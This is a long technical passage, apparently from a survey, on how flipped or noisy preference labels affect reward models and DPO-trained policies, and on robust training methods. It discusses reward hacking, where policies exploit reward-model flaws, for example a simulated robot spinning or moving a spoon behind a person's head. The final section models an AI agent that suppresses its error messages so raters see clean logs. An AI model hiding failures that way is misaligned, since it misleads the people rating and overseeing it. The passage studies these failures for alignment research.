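Their own figures are less reassuring. With 30% of labels flipped, 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 90% of their peak accuracy, but a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF kept only 78.9%. Percentages of peak accuracy make the loss look small because guessing is right 50% of the time. A model that kept 78.9% of a 70% peak accuracy would be right 55% of the time and would lose about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

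Shen and colleagues also found that the predicted probabilities moved closer to 50% as the flip rate rose, which is what the formula predicts. On UltraFeedback, this even improved calibration, reducing the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 0.183 to 0.086, presumably because the model had been overconfident when trained on the original labels.

Two years later Wu ran a similar experiment on HH-RLHF with DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion. The test set kept its original labels. At flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9, 2.5 and 4.5 points. At 50% it fell by 17.4 points, to chance.

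The margins fell much faster. On Wu's fitted curve, the average margin halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Under the formula, the margin halves at 25% for very close pairs and earlier for clear ones, so DeBERTa's result is about as expected. Gemma's halving point is higher than the formula allows for any pair. This may be because the formula assumes a model that fits the label frequencies exactly, which one pass over the data may not achieve, or because the fitted curve has the wrong shape. Wu suggests that larger models might tolerate more noise, but two models are too few to establish this.

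HH-RLHF also contained errors before Wu flipped any labels. Wu treats the new flips as adding to those errors, but two rounds of random flips partly cancel, since some labels flip back. If ε is the share of labels flipped in a round, the factors (1 − 2ε) multiply. If 25% of the original labels were wrong, flipping another 20% at random would leave 35% wrong, not the 45% that simple addition gives.

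With 30% of labels flipped, DeBERTa changed its verdict on 20.4% of the test pairs, although its accuracy fell by only 4.5 points. This would happen if about 12.5% of verdicts went from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably also occur between two models trained on the original labels from different random starts. Although the label errors were random, they also left the model with a stronger systematic preference for longer answers. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped, and at 50% the model more or less ranked answers by length.

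### Which labels to flip

Wu also flipped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the smallest margins or those with the largest. Flipping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models and changed DeBERTa's ranking of 40% of test pairs. Flipping the large-margin pairs left the signal largely intact and changed DeBERTa's ranking of 23%.

Wu explains this strange result by arguing that a reward model learns mostly from close pairs. The training loss partly supports this, because a correct label pulls on the scores with a strength of 1 − σ(margin), which is 0.5 for a tied pair and only 0.05 for a pair with a margin of 3. But flipping the label of that clear pair replaces a pull of 0.05 in the right direction with one of 0.95 in the wrong direction, so flips on clear pairs should do more damage than flips on close ones, the opposite of what the experiment found.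 Until someone reproduces it, the experiment is weak evidence that errors on close pairs are more harmful.

The Bradley-Terry model predicts more labeling errors on pairs whose answers are close in quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for raters and took its scores as the true reward. They produced two versions of a set of 300,000 labels. In the first, the higher-scoring answer always won. In the second, they drew each winner at random using the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels.

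That figure resembles the 30% in the flipping experiments, but this kind of noise is much less harmful. The recorded frequencies match the reward model's assumptions, so the margins do not shrink. The disagreements also reveal the size of the margins, whereas labels without any noise would show only which answer is better.

### How many more labels noise costs

More data helps when flips are random. A flip rate of ε multiplies the preferred output's lead over 50% by 1 − 2ε, while the random error in an observed frequency shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. Reaching the same certainty about a close pair therefore takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is about 6 times as many at a flip rate of 0.3, 25 times at 0.4 and 100 times at 0.45.

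Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a result of this form for DPO and related methods. They assume that the model represents prompts as points in two clusters, one for each correct answer, and that training stops after a limited number of steps. With N labelled examples, the share of new examples that the model gets wrong stays close to zero as long as

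$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

where γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed. The O hides a constant, so nobody can read off a safe flip rate for a real dataset. But the direction is clear: with tight clusters and plenty of data, a model can tolerate flip rates close to one half, and with loose clusters the number of examples it needs grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), leaving aside logarithmic factors.

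Im and Li's experiments with Llama models fit this pattern. They trained the models on statements that do or don't express a given attitude. Accuracy began to fall at a higher flip rate for "willingness to make acausal trades", where the clusters were far apart, than for "desire to remove safety precautions", where they were close together. Among the models, an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter model had the clusters furthest apart and was the most robust, while a 3-billion-parameter model had them closest together and was the least robust.

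The researchers expect the theorem to hold when flip rates vary between examples, with epsilon replaced by the average flip rate, because the average determines how many labels are wrong. This is safe only if the flip rate doesn't depend on the content. In the example above, the hard pairs came out reversed even though the average flip rate was 16%. The theorem also covers only the share of examples a model gets wrong on data like the training data, not the regret of a policy that moves away from that data.

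Aouad and colleagues come closer to the policy. They ask how much true reward a policy can gain when M comparisons are available and its KL divergence from the starting model may not exceed K. In a simplified model where the rewards of answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, they prove that

$$\text{gain} \le s\,\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The ceiling is the same with and without Bradley-Terry noise, because its proof depends only on how many different answers appear in the comparisons. Noise lowers the guaranteed gain below this ceiling by a factor that depends on the amount of noise relative to s, but it does not change how the gain grows with more data. That growth is slow. If p is 1, increasing the comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by about 10%.

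To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The square root of log M explained 97–99% of the variation in the gain with noiseless labels and about 95–96% with noisy ones. For the smallest model with noisy labels, log M fit slightly better than its square root, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain.

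These gains are also the best that each reward model could deliver, because the researchers measured the true reward at every number of candidate answers and reported the peak. A developer with real raters can't measure the true reward and may well keep optimising past the peak. The theory suggests increasing K only in step with log(pM), since a larger K gives the policy more room to exploit errors without adding data to correct them.

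### Why test accuracy can hide the damage

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy on labelled pairs kept out of training. If those test labels contain random errors too, the flip formula applies to the accuracy itself. A model that is right on a fraction a of pairs appears to be right on ε + (1 − 2ε)a of them. With a quarter of the test labels wrong, true accuracies of 90% and 80% look like 70% and 65%. On the same assumption, Wu's drop of 4.5 points would really be 9 points. Systematic errors are worse, because when the test labels share a bias that the reward model learned from raters, its biased choices count as correct.

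Accuracy also ignores the size of the margins, on which reinforcement learning depends.

A more serious problem would remain even if the test labels were perfect. The test covers outputs that the starting model commonly produces, while training pushes the policy toward the highest-scoring outputs, even if the starting model rarely produces them. Suppose one in a thousand answers has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above all others, and the reward model ranks the rest correctly. Only 0.2% of random test pairs include a flawed answer, so accuracy is at least 99.8%. Yet picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers selects a flawed one about 6% of the time, rising to 63% with 1,000 answers and nearly 100% with 8,192.

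Reinforcement learning can also produce a policy that mostly gives flawed answers. If the reward model scores a flawed type of answer 10λ above everything else, where λ is the strength of the KL penalty, that type rises from 0.1% of the starting model's answers to 96% of those from the policy that maximizes the penalized reward. So a reward model can have a very low average error on the starting model's outputs and still lead to nearly the greatest regret possible. A stronger penalty limits the damage, but it also limits the gains from everything the reward model got right.

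### From the reward model to the policy

The gap between accuracy and policy quality was already clear in robotics. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 error-free labels and then trained simulated robots on the learned rewards. They compared the results with robots trained on the true reward:

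| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the first task, the robot arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. Fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the reward model gave a small bonus for speed. The policy eventually spun much faster than any training example, and at those speeds the bonus outweighed everything else. In the feeding task, nearly every training example approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model had learned to reward a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth. The policy therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

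Tien and colleagues simulated several kinds of imperfect rater, including one who flipped 10% of labels at random and a Boltzmann-rational rater with a beta of 1. In every case, the reward model's test accuracy stayed high while policy performance fell sharply. The Boltzmann-rational rater got under 3% of labels wrong, and the resulting reward model was at least as accurate on the test set as the one trained on perfect labels.

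In the feeding task, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the training situations than the one learned from perfect labels (a distance of 0.136 against 0.165). In the situations that the policies reached, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130). These are averages over three runs, so the exact numbers matter less than the reversal.

More labels did not help here. In one comparison, a larger dataset led to a worse policy, although the share of wrong labels was nearly the same in both datasets (2.7% and 2.9%). A likely reason is that extra labels average out errors on behaviour in the dataset but add little about behaviour the policy discovers later. Penalising the policy for entering situations outside the training data made the results worse, because the penalty relied on a learned estimate that the policy could also exploit. Language-model developers calculate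 the KL penalty directly from the probabilities of the policy and the reference model, so this failure may not carry over to language models. Not every task failed. On a running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the reward model trained on the most labels correctly scored the better policy higher.

In an experiment with language models, Wu used reward models trained on flipped labels to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The reward model trained on the original labels served as the judge. Answers picked using original-label rewards scored 0.335 higher than a random answer. This gain shrank as the flip rate rose and reached zero at 50%, where the labels contain no information. Yet every reward model's own scores rose with the number of candidates, even when the model was trained on pure noise, so developers can't detect the problem from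 the score they see during optimisation. The choice of judge probably exaggerates the gain from the original labels, because the judge and that reward model share training data and biases.

Direct preference methods are also vulnerable to wrong labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) trained policies with DPO and a related method, SimPO, on labels whose flip rate depended on the pair, and answer quality fell rapidly as the share of flipped labels rose. Accuracy fell faster on the dataset with the bigger gap between chosen and rejected answers. That seems to conflict with Im and Li's finding that well-separated data is more robust, but the accuracy of models trained on that dataset also started much higher and had further to fall.

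Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a related method, measures the effect on the policy more directly because it checks answers against stored ones instead of using a reward model. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaced growing shares of the stored mathematics answers with wrong ones. Accuracy fell steadily, with measurable losses at 20–30% and no threshold below which the errors were harmless. With every stored answer wrong, accuracy on AIME, a hard competition test, was 11.4% below the result with clean data. These errors were wrong answers rather than reversed preferences, but the results are evidence against assuming that a policy averages out moderate noise.

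### The same number of errors in different places

The study by Li, Kethireddy and Das tests most directly whether the location of the errors matters to the policy. They trained three simulated robots on comparisons of movement clips. The labels started out correct according to the true reward, and the researchers then flipped 10–40% of them, either at random or only on the pairs that the current reward model scored as nearly equal. The numbers are the true reward that the final policy earned, averaged over five runs:

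| Labels flipped | Walker, random | Walker, near-equal | HalfCheetah, random | HalfCheetah, near-equal | Quadruped, random | Quadruped, near-equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 848 | 918 | 652 | 550 | 575 | 460 |
| 20% | 633 | 674 | 555 | 455 | 328 | 340 |
| 30% | 363 | 498 | 473 | 182 | 313 | 195 |
| 40% | 120 | 113 | 309 | 2 | 102 | 120 |

In HalfCheetah, at a 30% error rate, flipping labels on near-equal pairs left less than half the reward that random flips did. In Walker, these flips did slightly less harm than random ones at most error rates. All of these runs used RIME, a method for filtering out wrong labels, so the results partly depend on which errors it catches.

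"Near-equal" here means that the reward model predicted similar rewards for both clips, even if their true rewards differed. Every such pair got the wrong label, and the set of mislabeled pairs changed as the model's predictions changed. Real raters don't know which pairs these are, so this is close to a worst case. When Li and colleagues instead flipped labels on clips with similar movements, Walker earned 360 at a 40% flip rate, compared with 120 under random flips. Similar clips usually have similar rewards, so confusing them does little harm. The other two robots did not benefit from this change.

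Li and colleagues report that when 10% of labels were flipped, noise that depended on the content led to lower rewards than random noise in 83% of cases. This shows a tendency at most, because the count includes differences as small as 568 against 575, while individual runs varied by well over 100.

They also used AI raters in place of artificial flips. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model got 45.8% of its labels wrong, mostly on pairs of nearly identical images. The resulting policy scored −201, compared with −2,237 for the same share of random flips. Although nearly half the labels were wrong, they kept the useful part of the signal. But a 32-billion-parameter rater, with only 7% of labels wrong, produced a policy that scored −158, well below the −22 under random flips at the same rate. The larger rater was tested in only one run, so this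 difference may be due to chance. If it isn't, the rater's errors did more harm than the same number of random errors because of which pairs it mislabeled.

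## Training methods that allow for wrong labels

A preference label alone doesn't show whether it is wrong, so a training method that allows for wrong labels has to make assumptions about them. The simplest assumption is that every label has the same known probability of being flipped. Some methods instead estimate a separate probability for each pair of responses. Others use no such probability and give little weight to labels that conflict with the rest of the data.

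### One known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive a loss that is right on average despite the flips. Write L(w,l) for the usual loss when the label says that output w beat output l, and L(l,w) for the loss on the reversed label. Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss L̂ should equal the loss on the true label, whichever output the rater preferred:

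$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat L(w,l) + \varepsilon\,\hat L(l,w) = L(w,l),$$
$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat L(l,w) + \varepsilon\,\hat L(w,l) = L(l,w).$$

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, gives

$$\hat L(w,l) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) - \varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

At a flip rate of 0.3, Robust DPO multiplies the loss on the recorded label by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 and subtracts 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 times the loss on the opposite label. The same correction works for an ordinary reward model.

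With the Bradley-Terry loss, the formula simplifies. If m is the margin that the model gives the recorded winner, L(l,w) is exactly L(w,l) + m, so

$$\hat L(w,l) = L(w,l) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

The correction adds a constant incentive to widen the margin. The gradient of the ordinary loss shrinks as the margin grows, but this incentive does not, so on a pair with only one label the corrected loss keeps falling as the margin goes to infinity. Only conflicting labels on the same or similar pairs can limit the margin. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this problem in their proofs by assuming that the model's parameters are bounded.

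The correction also makes the loss noisier. The variance of the corrected loss on a pair is ε(1 − ε)m²/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1.3m² at a flip rate ε of 0.3, 6m² at 0.4 and about 25m² at 0.45. The paper describes the variance as bounded, but it calculates it before dividing by 1 − 2ε. Leaving out the division doesn't help, because the useful part of the loss then shrinks towards zero as ε approaches one half.

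For a simplified class of policies with d parameters, trained on n labels, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the regret is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

Regret here is relative to the best policy under the KL-penalised objective. The bound holds only if the starting model's answers cover all the relevant features. It implies the same number of extra labels as the calculation in the previous section. The correction restores the margins but not the information lost through flipped labels.

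### Label smoothing, and flips in the likelihood

Label smoothing is an older technique that looks almost the same, except that it adds the second term instead of subtracting it:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) + \varepsilon\,L(l,w).$$

On average, label smoothing has the same effect as flipping the labels a second time. If every rater prefers A to B and 30% of labels flip, A wins 70% of the recorded comparisons. Smoothing with epsilon at 0.3 lowers the model's target to 58%, and the margin falls from 0.85 to 0.32. Smoothing can still help when each pair has only one label, because it keeps that label from pushing the margin above 0.85.

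Developers can also build the flips into the predicted probability of the recorded label and train on

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big].$$

Chowdhury and colleagues call this loss biased because its average differs from the clean loss. But with enough labels and the right epsilon, it is still lowest at the true margin, because the model correctly predicts the recorded frequencies there. Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random, which is equivalent to this correction with a flip rate of 0.05.

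The three corrections treat a surprising label very differently. The table gives the strength with which one label pulls the scores towards the recorded winner, at a flip rate of 0.3:

| Model's probability for the recorded winner | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Robust DPO | Flips in the likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.65 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.05 | −0.25 | 0.80 | 0.03 |

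If the model gives a label a 5% chance, the label is probably wrong, yet robust DPO responds to it more strongly than any other method does. Robust DPO relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones. When the likelihood includes the chance that a label was flipped, such a label has almost no effect on training.

### Testing robust DPO, and guessing the rate

Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO by training a model to complete film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They removed pairs whose rewards differed by 0.1 or less and flipped 40% of the remaining labels. The policy trained with robust DPO had an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. Ordinary DPO averaged 0.88 and label smoothing 0.83. When they trained a reward model first and then a policy, correcting for the flipped labels raised the average reward from 0.78 to 0.94.

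The researchers set the flip rate in these tests, so they knew what it was. They did not know the rate for HH-RLHF, so they tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and kept 0.1 because it gave the best accuracy on part of the test set. That value is therefore not an estimate of how many labels are wrong. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO, which had no equivalent setting to tune.

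A wrong guess can do real damage. If A wins a share q of the recorded comparisons and the developer assumes a flip rate e, robust DPO infers that raters prefer A with probability

$$\hat p = \frac{q-e}{1-2e}.$$

Underestimating the flip rate is much safer than overestimating it. Suppose raters prefer A 90% of the time and 20% of labels flip, so that 74% of the labels favor A (q = 0.74). Correcting for the true flip rate of 20% gives an estimated preference of 90%. Assuming a 10% flip rate gives 80%, which is still closer than the uncorrected 74%. But assuming 30% gives 110%, which no margin can produce, so the loss falls without limit as the margin grows, and the margin keeps growing until something else stops it.

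A developer with repeated labels for the same pair can rule out some guesses about the flip rate, ε. If the rate is the same for every pair, no output can win more than 1 − ε of its recorded comparisons, so if 95% of a pair's many labels agree, the rate can't be above 5%. This test assumes that raters make mistakes as often on obvious pairs as on difficult ones, which is unlikely.

### A different flip rate for each pair

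*When Human Preferences Flip* drops that assumption. Its method, FA-DPO, puts flips in the likelihood but gives each pair i its own flip rate:

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_i)\,p_i + \varepsilon_i\,(1-p_i)\big].$$

Here p_i is the policy's implied probability that the recorded winner is better. FA-DPO estimates ε_i by logistic regression on features based on the answers' lengths, how predictable their text is under the policy, and the policy's implied rewards for them. Training begins with a warm-up, in which the partly trained policy helps to fit the flip estimator. It then alternates between updating the policy and updating the estimator.

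The pull on the scores is the ordinary pull, 1 − p_i, multiplied by

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon_i)\,p_i}{(1-2\varepsilon_i)\,p_i + \varepsilon_i}.$$

When the policy rates two answers as equally good, p_i is 0.5. If the estimated flip rate is zero, the pull is 0.5, as in ordinary DPO. At a flip rate of 0.3 the pull falls to 0.2, and at 0.5 the label has no effect. At 0.8 the pull is −0.3, so training moves towards the answer labelled as worse. FA-DPO can correct a label as well as ignore it, but it reverses correct labels if the estimator is wrong.

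It is impossible to tell from the labels alone which of these is happening. Replacing ε_i with 1 − ε_i and p_i with 1 − p_i leaves the loss unchanged, so "raters prefer A and recorded it correctly" fits the data exactly as well as "raters prefer B and every label flipped". FA-DPO relies on the early policy to choose between such explanations. Without the warm-up, accuracy in one experiment fell from 97–99% to 77–85%. The paper's two main theorems don't resolve the ambiguity. One proves that training finds the right policy if the flip estimates are correct, and the other proves that it finds the right flip estimates if the policy is correct.

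FA-DPO also can't represent a common error, in which raters wrongly favour the longer answer. All its features stay the same when the two answers swap places, so the estimator can learn that raters make more mistakes on pairs with very different lengths, but not which answer those mistakes favour. To represent this bias, the flip rate would have to depend on whether the recorded winner was the longer answer.

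To test the method, the researchers used a logistic model with the same kinds of features to choose which labels to flip, reversing every pair with a predicted flip probability of at least 0.8. They restricted FA-DPO's estimator to length so that it wouldn't exactly match the source of the flips. On UltraFeedback, after removing pairs with close scores and flipping 40% of labels, they found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with FA-DPO ranked 78.9% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 65.0% for DPO and 66.6% for the best of the other methods. These are large gains, but the wrong labels were unusually easy to find because a simple rule based on visible features determined every flip.

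FA-DPO's advantage over DPO nearly disappeared when no extra labels were flipped. A 1-billion-parameter policy trained on UltraFeedback won 66.85% of its comparisons with the starting model when trained with FA-DPO and 67.00% when trained with DPO. FA-DPO's accuracy on test pairs was still nearly five points higher.

### Losses that need no flip rate

A symmetric loss is one for which a label's loss and the loss on its reversal always add up to the same constant, K. If R is a model's average loss on clean labels, its average loss after random flips is

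$$(1-\varepsilon)\,R + \varepsilon\,(K-R) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,R + \varepsilon K.$$

For some loss functions, the loss on a preference pair and the loss on the same pair with its label flipped always add up to a constant K. If each label has the same chance epsilon of being flipped, and epsilon is below 50%, the flips rescale and shift every model's expected loss in the same way. The model with the lowest expected loss on clean labels therefore also has the lowest on noisy ones, and the developer doesn't need to know epsilon. The sigmoid loss σ(−m), where m is the preferred response's reward minus the rejected one's, has this property with K = 1, but the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't.

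In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use symmetric losses in a method called SymPO. They prove that with unlimited data the learned reward ranks outputs correctly, and that any reward that ranks outputs correctly yields a policy better than the starting model. That policy could still have large regret relative to the best policy.

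The method loses information about margins. If A wins 51% of its comparisons with B, the sigmoid loss is lowest when A's margin over B is infinite, just as it would be if A won 99%. In practice, training stops long before that, but the final margins then depend partly on when it stops. This is a serious drawback if the scores are meant for reinforcement learning.

Nishimori and colleagues tested several losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit had the higher reward. With 30% of labels flipped, accuracy was 80.9% with the sigmoid loss and 66.2% with the Bradley-Terry loss. In theory both losses preserve the order of each pair, so the gap must come from limited data. Training ran for 100 passes over 10,000 pairs, which is long enough for a model to memorise wrong labels.

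The gains were smaller with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With 40% of labels flipped, its answers beat reference answers 82.1% of the time on HH-RLHF, compared with 79.6% for DPO. On UltraFeedback the figures were 60.7% and 55.5%. About half of each advantage, 1.3 and 3.0 points respectively, was present without any flipped labels. That half may come from robustness to errors in the original labels or from some other benefit of the loss.

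Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes flip rates don't depend on content. It allows errors to be more common in one direction than the other, as long as both rates stay below 50%. One of their motivating examples, a rater who always prefers GPT-4's answers regardless of quality, falls outside this limit because every label that should favour the other model is flipped. A reward model trained on such labels can learn to reward GPT-4's style. The published version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), claims "competitive or higher performance" compared with other robust methods when noise is high.

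### Limiting the influence of outliers

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) uses robust statistics to study how far a tiny share of flipped labels moves the learned parameters. A loss is "redescending" if this influence falls to zero for labels to which the model assigns extremely low probability. Robust DPO is not redescending, as its pull of 1.70 on a label with a 5% probability suggests.

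Their own loss, Hölder-DPO, passes. With p as the model's probability for the recorded winner and the usual setting, it is

$$-3p^2 + 2p^3.$$

With this setting, the loss on a label and the loss on its reverse always add up to −1, so Hölder-DPO is also a symmetric loss and the argument for SymPO applies to it. Fujisawa and colleagues write that no existing method is redescending, but their proof covers five methods that don't include the sigmoid loss, whose pull, p(1 − p), also falls to zero for very unlikely labels.

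Hölder-DPO additionally estimates the flip rate, without any clean labels. The estimate simplifies to

$$\hat\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{\text{mean}(p)\,\text{mean}(p^2)}{\text{mean}(p^3)},$$

where the averages run over the dataset. If the model gives all correct labels the same high probability and all wrong ones a probability near zero, the formula returns the true share of wrong labels. But it responds to any variation in p. Take raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model and make no recording errors, and suppose they prefer one output 95% of the time on half the pairs and 60% of the time on the rest. A model that fits them perfectly produces an estimated flip rate of 16%. The method assumes that a good model gives wrong labels almost no probability, and on close pairs that is false.

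On the film-review task, which again excluded close pairs, the estimates were accurate up to a true flip rate of 20% and then levelled off. At a true rate of 40%, Hölder-DPO estimated 23.7%, and 92.9% of the labels it flagged were wrong, so it found only 55% of the flips. A different setting found 86% of them but also flagged about 11% of the correct labels. The researchers note that their usual setting beat the other methods in every experiment, so careful tuning may be unnecessary for training. But choosing a setting that estimates the flip rate accurately seems to require already knowing the rate.

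### A bound for errors placed anywhere

These guarantees cover random flips or very small amounts of contamination. A worst-case guarantee has to allow for errors that fall wherever they do the most harm, and majority voting provides a simple one. Suppose developers collect many labels on every pair, and an adversary may change up to a share ε of the labels on each. This moves the recorded frequency by at most ε. The majority can therefore point to the wrong output only if raters prefer the right one less than 50% + ε of the time. For Bradley-Terry raters, the regret from choosing the majority's output instead of the better one is at most

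$$\log\frac{1+2\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

When an adversary controls 10% of a pair's labels, no method can guarantee finding the preferred response from those labels alone unless the reward margin exceeds 0.41. At 30%, the margin must exceed 1.39. An adversary who changes 10% of the labels can make either a 60% preference for A or a 60% preference for B look like an even split. If the flips are random instead, a method can detect even the smallest margin with enough labels.

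The bound weakens if the limit on changed labels applies to the whole dataset instead of to each pair. An adversary who controls 5% of all labels can change a quarter of the labels on a fifth of the pairs, which is enough to turn a 75% preference on those pairs into a tie. If each pair has only one label, changing that label reverses the preference, and the change can be detected only from labels on similar pairs.

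### Removing suspect labels

Developers can also train only on the labels that look right. A model that filters its own training data may reinforce its own mistakes, so Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, train two reward models side by side. In every batch, each model selects the pairs whose labels best match its own predictions, and the other model trains on those pairs. Training also moves from easy pairs to harder ones. In the paper's tests, this method, called Collaborative Reward Modeling, beat a version in which each model filtered its own data.

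The main result is a gain of 9.94 percentage points in accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, from 64.4% to 74.4%, after training on HH-RLHF with 40% of labels flipped. On HH-RLHF's own test set, the gain was only 1.1 points, though errors in the test labels probably hide part of the improvement. With no added flips, the gain on RewardBench was larger, at 11.1 points, so most of the benefit on RewardBench can't come from removing the injected errors. It may come from removing errors already in the data, or from training on clearer examples.

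The developer must also decide how many pairs to keep. By default, the method keeps a share equal to one minus the assumed flip rate. Zhang and colleagues report competitive results when they keep anywhere from 70% to 90% of pairs, so an exact estimate of the flip rate is less important, at least for the noise levels they tested.

Deciding which labels are noise is harder. Zhang and colleagues treat pairs with unstable or near-random predictions as noisy, but when they inspected these pairs, they found that many contained answers people have difficulty telling apart. Removing such pairs discards evidence that the two answers are nearly equal. Pan and colleagues' SelectiveRM selects its data by optimal transport, a technique for matching two distributions with the least total mismatch. Here too, a label that fits the rest poorly may not be an error.

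Suppose 75% of raters prefer A, 25% prefer B, and everyone records their preference correctly. A filter that removes the least expected quarter of the labels may delete exactly the minority's choices and leave a unanimous vote for A. Correcting the loss can have the same result. If a developer treats the disagreement as a 25% flip rate, robust DPO estimates the probability that raters prefer A as (0.75 − 0.25)/0.5, or 100%. Both methods can make divided raters look unanimous, and collecting more labels only reinforces the error.

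Fujisawa and colleagues applied their method to the original HH-RLHF labels and estimated that about 25% were wrong. Removing the flagged pairs improved the GPT-4-judged win rate of every training method they tried, and ordinary DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the full data. Many of the pairs they inspected involved harmful requests that a model should refuse, but both answers supplied information. These labels aren't simple mistakes, because the rater had no good option and may have chosen the answer that seemed less harmful. Deleting these pairs may remove confusing labels, but it also leaves the reward model with fewer examples of the requests where its judgement matters most for safety.

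### What happens when other researchers run the test

Each method comes out ahead in its own paper. Robust DPO appears in all five studies, so it offers a check on how well such results carry over. All these figures come from tests with 40% of labels flipped:

| Study | Data and measure | Ordinary loss | Robust DPO | Study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Film reviews, average reward | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
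| Nishimori and colleagues | HH-RLHF, win rate | 79.6% | 79.7% | 82.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | HH-RLHF, reward model accuracy | 60.0% | 56.4% | 61.1% |
| *When Human Preferences Flip* | UltraFeedback, accuracy (1-billion-parameter model) | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| Fujisawa and colleagues | OASST1 (multilingual chats), win rate (8-billion-parameter model) | 58.0% | 57.4% | 63.1% |

Outside its own paper, robust DPO did about as well as the ordinary loss in two of these tests and worse in the other two. The UltraFeedback test violates robust DPO's assumption of a constant flip rate, but the others used random flips. Nishimori and colleagues also gave it the rate of injected flips, though this was probably lower than the total error rate. If a quarter of the HH-RLHF labels were already wrong, flipping 40% at random would leave 45% wrong, and a correction for 40% would restore only half of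 the lost lead. The constant bonus for wider margins may also cause a large model to memorise labels that it is trained on only once.

Some results are better. When Zhang and colleagues trained policies directly on HH-RLHF with 40% of the preference labels flipped, robust DPO won 75% of helpfulness comparisons, while ordinary DPO won 70%. The paper reports both kinds of test, so the result depends on the measure as well as the data.

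The choice of data also makes methods that look for outliers seem better than they are. The film-review experiments and the UltraFeedback test of FA-DPO excluded close pairs before flipping labels. Fujisawa and colleagues reported nearly perfect detection of wrong labels on a version of HH-RLHF in which GPT-4 had written the preferred answers. Ordinary DPO in the FA-DPO study reached 98.9% accuracy on that version before any labels were flipped, so a reversed label is easy to detect. Real errors are probably most common on the kinds of pairs that these tests remove or make easy.

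A better test would start with ordinary labels, have careful raters recheck a random sample, and measure how many real errors each method finds and how many minority preferences it deletes. The test would still miss errors that the raters can't recognise. If 80% of raters prefer an answer because they can't see that its source is invented, robust DPO with an assumed flip rate of 15% raises the inferred preference for that answer to 93%.

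## Raters who cannot check the output

A careful rater may still choose the worse of two outputs if she can't see what makes it worse. An AI agent that installs software or searches the web does most of its work out of sight, and the rater judges it from a short log. A long proof is fully visible, but a rater without the time or training to follow it can't check it either. These errors don't cancel out over many labels as random mistakes do, because everyone who sees the same log lacks the same facts.

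### Why the clean log wins

Suppose two agents install software. The honest agent succeeds in 60% of its runs, and its log shows an error whenever it fails. The hiding agent succeeds in 50% of its runs and suppresses its error messages, so its log is always clean. A success is worth 1 and a failure 0. The rater sees only the logs and assumes that a clean log means a 90% chance of success.

| | Honest agent | Hiding agent |
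|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 50% |
| Share of clean logs | 60% | 100% |
| Success rate as the rater sees it | 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% | 90% |

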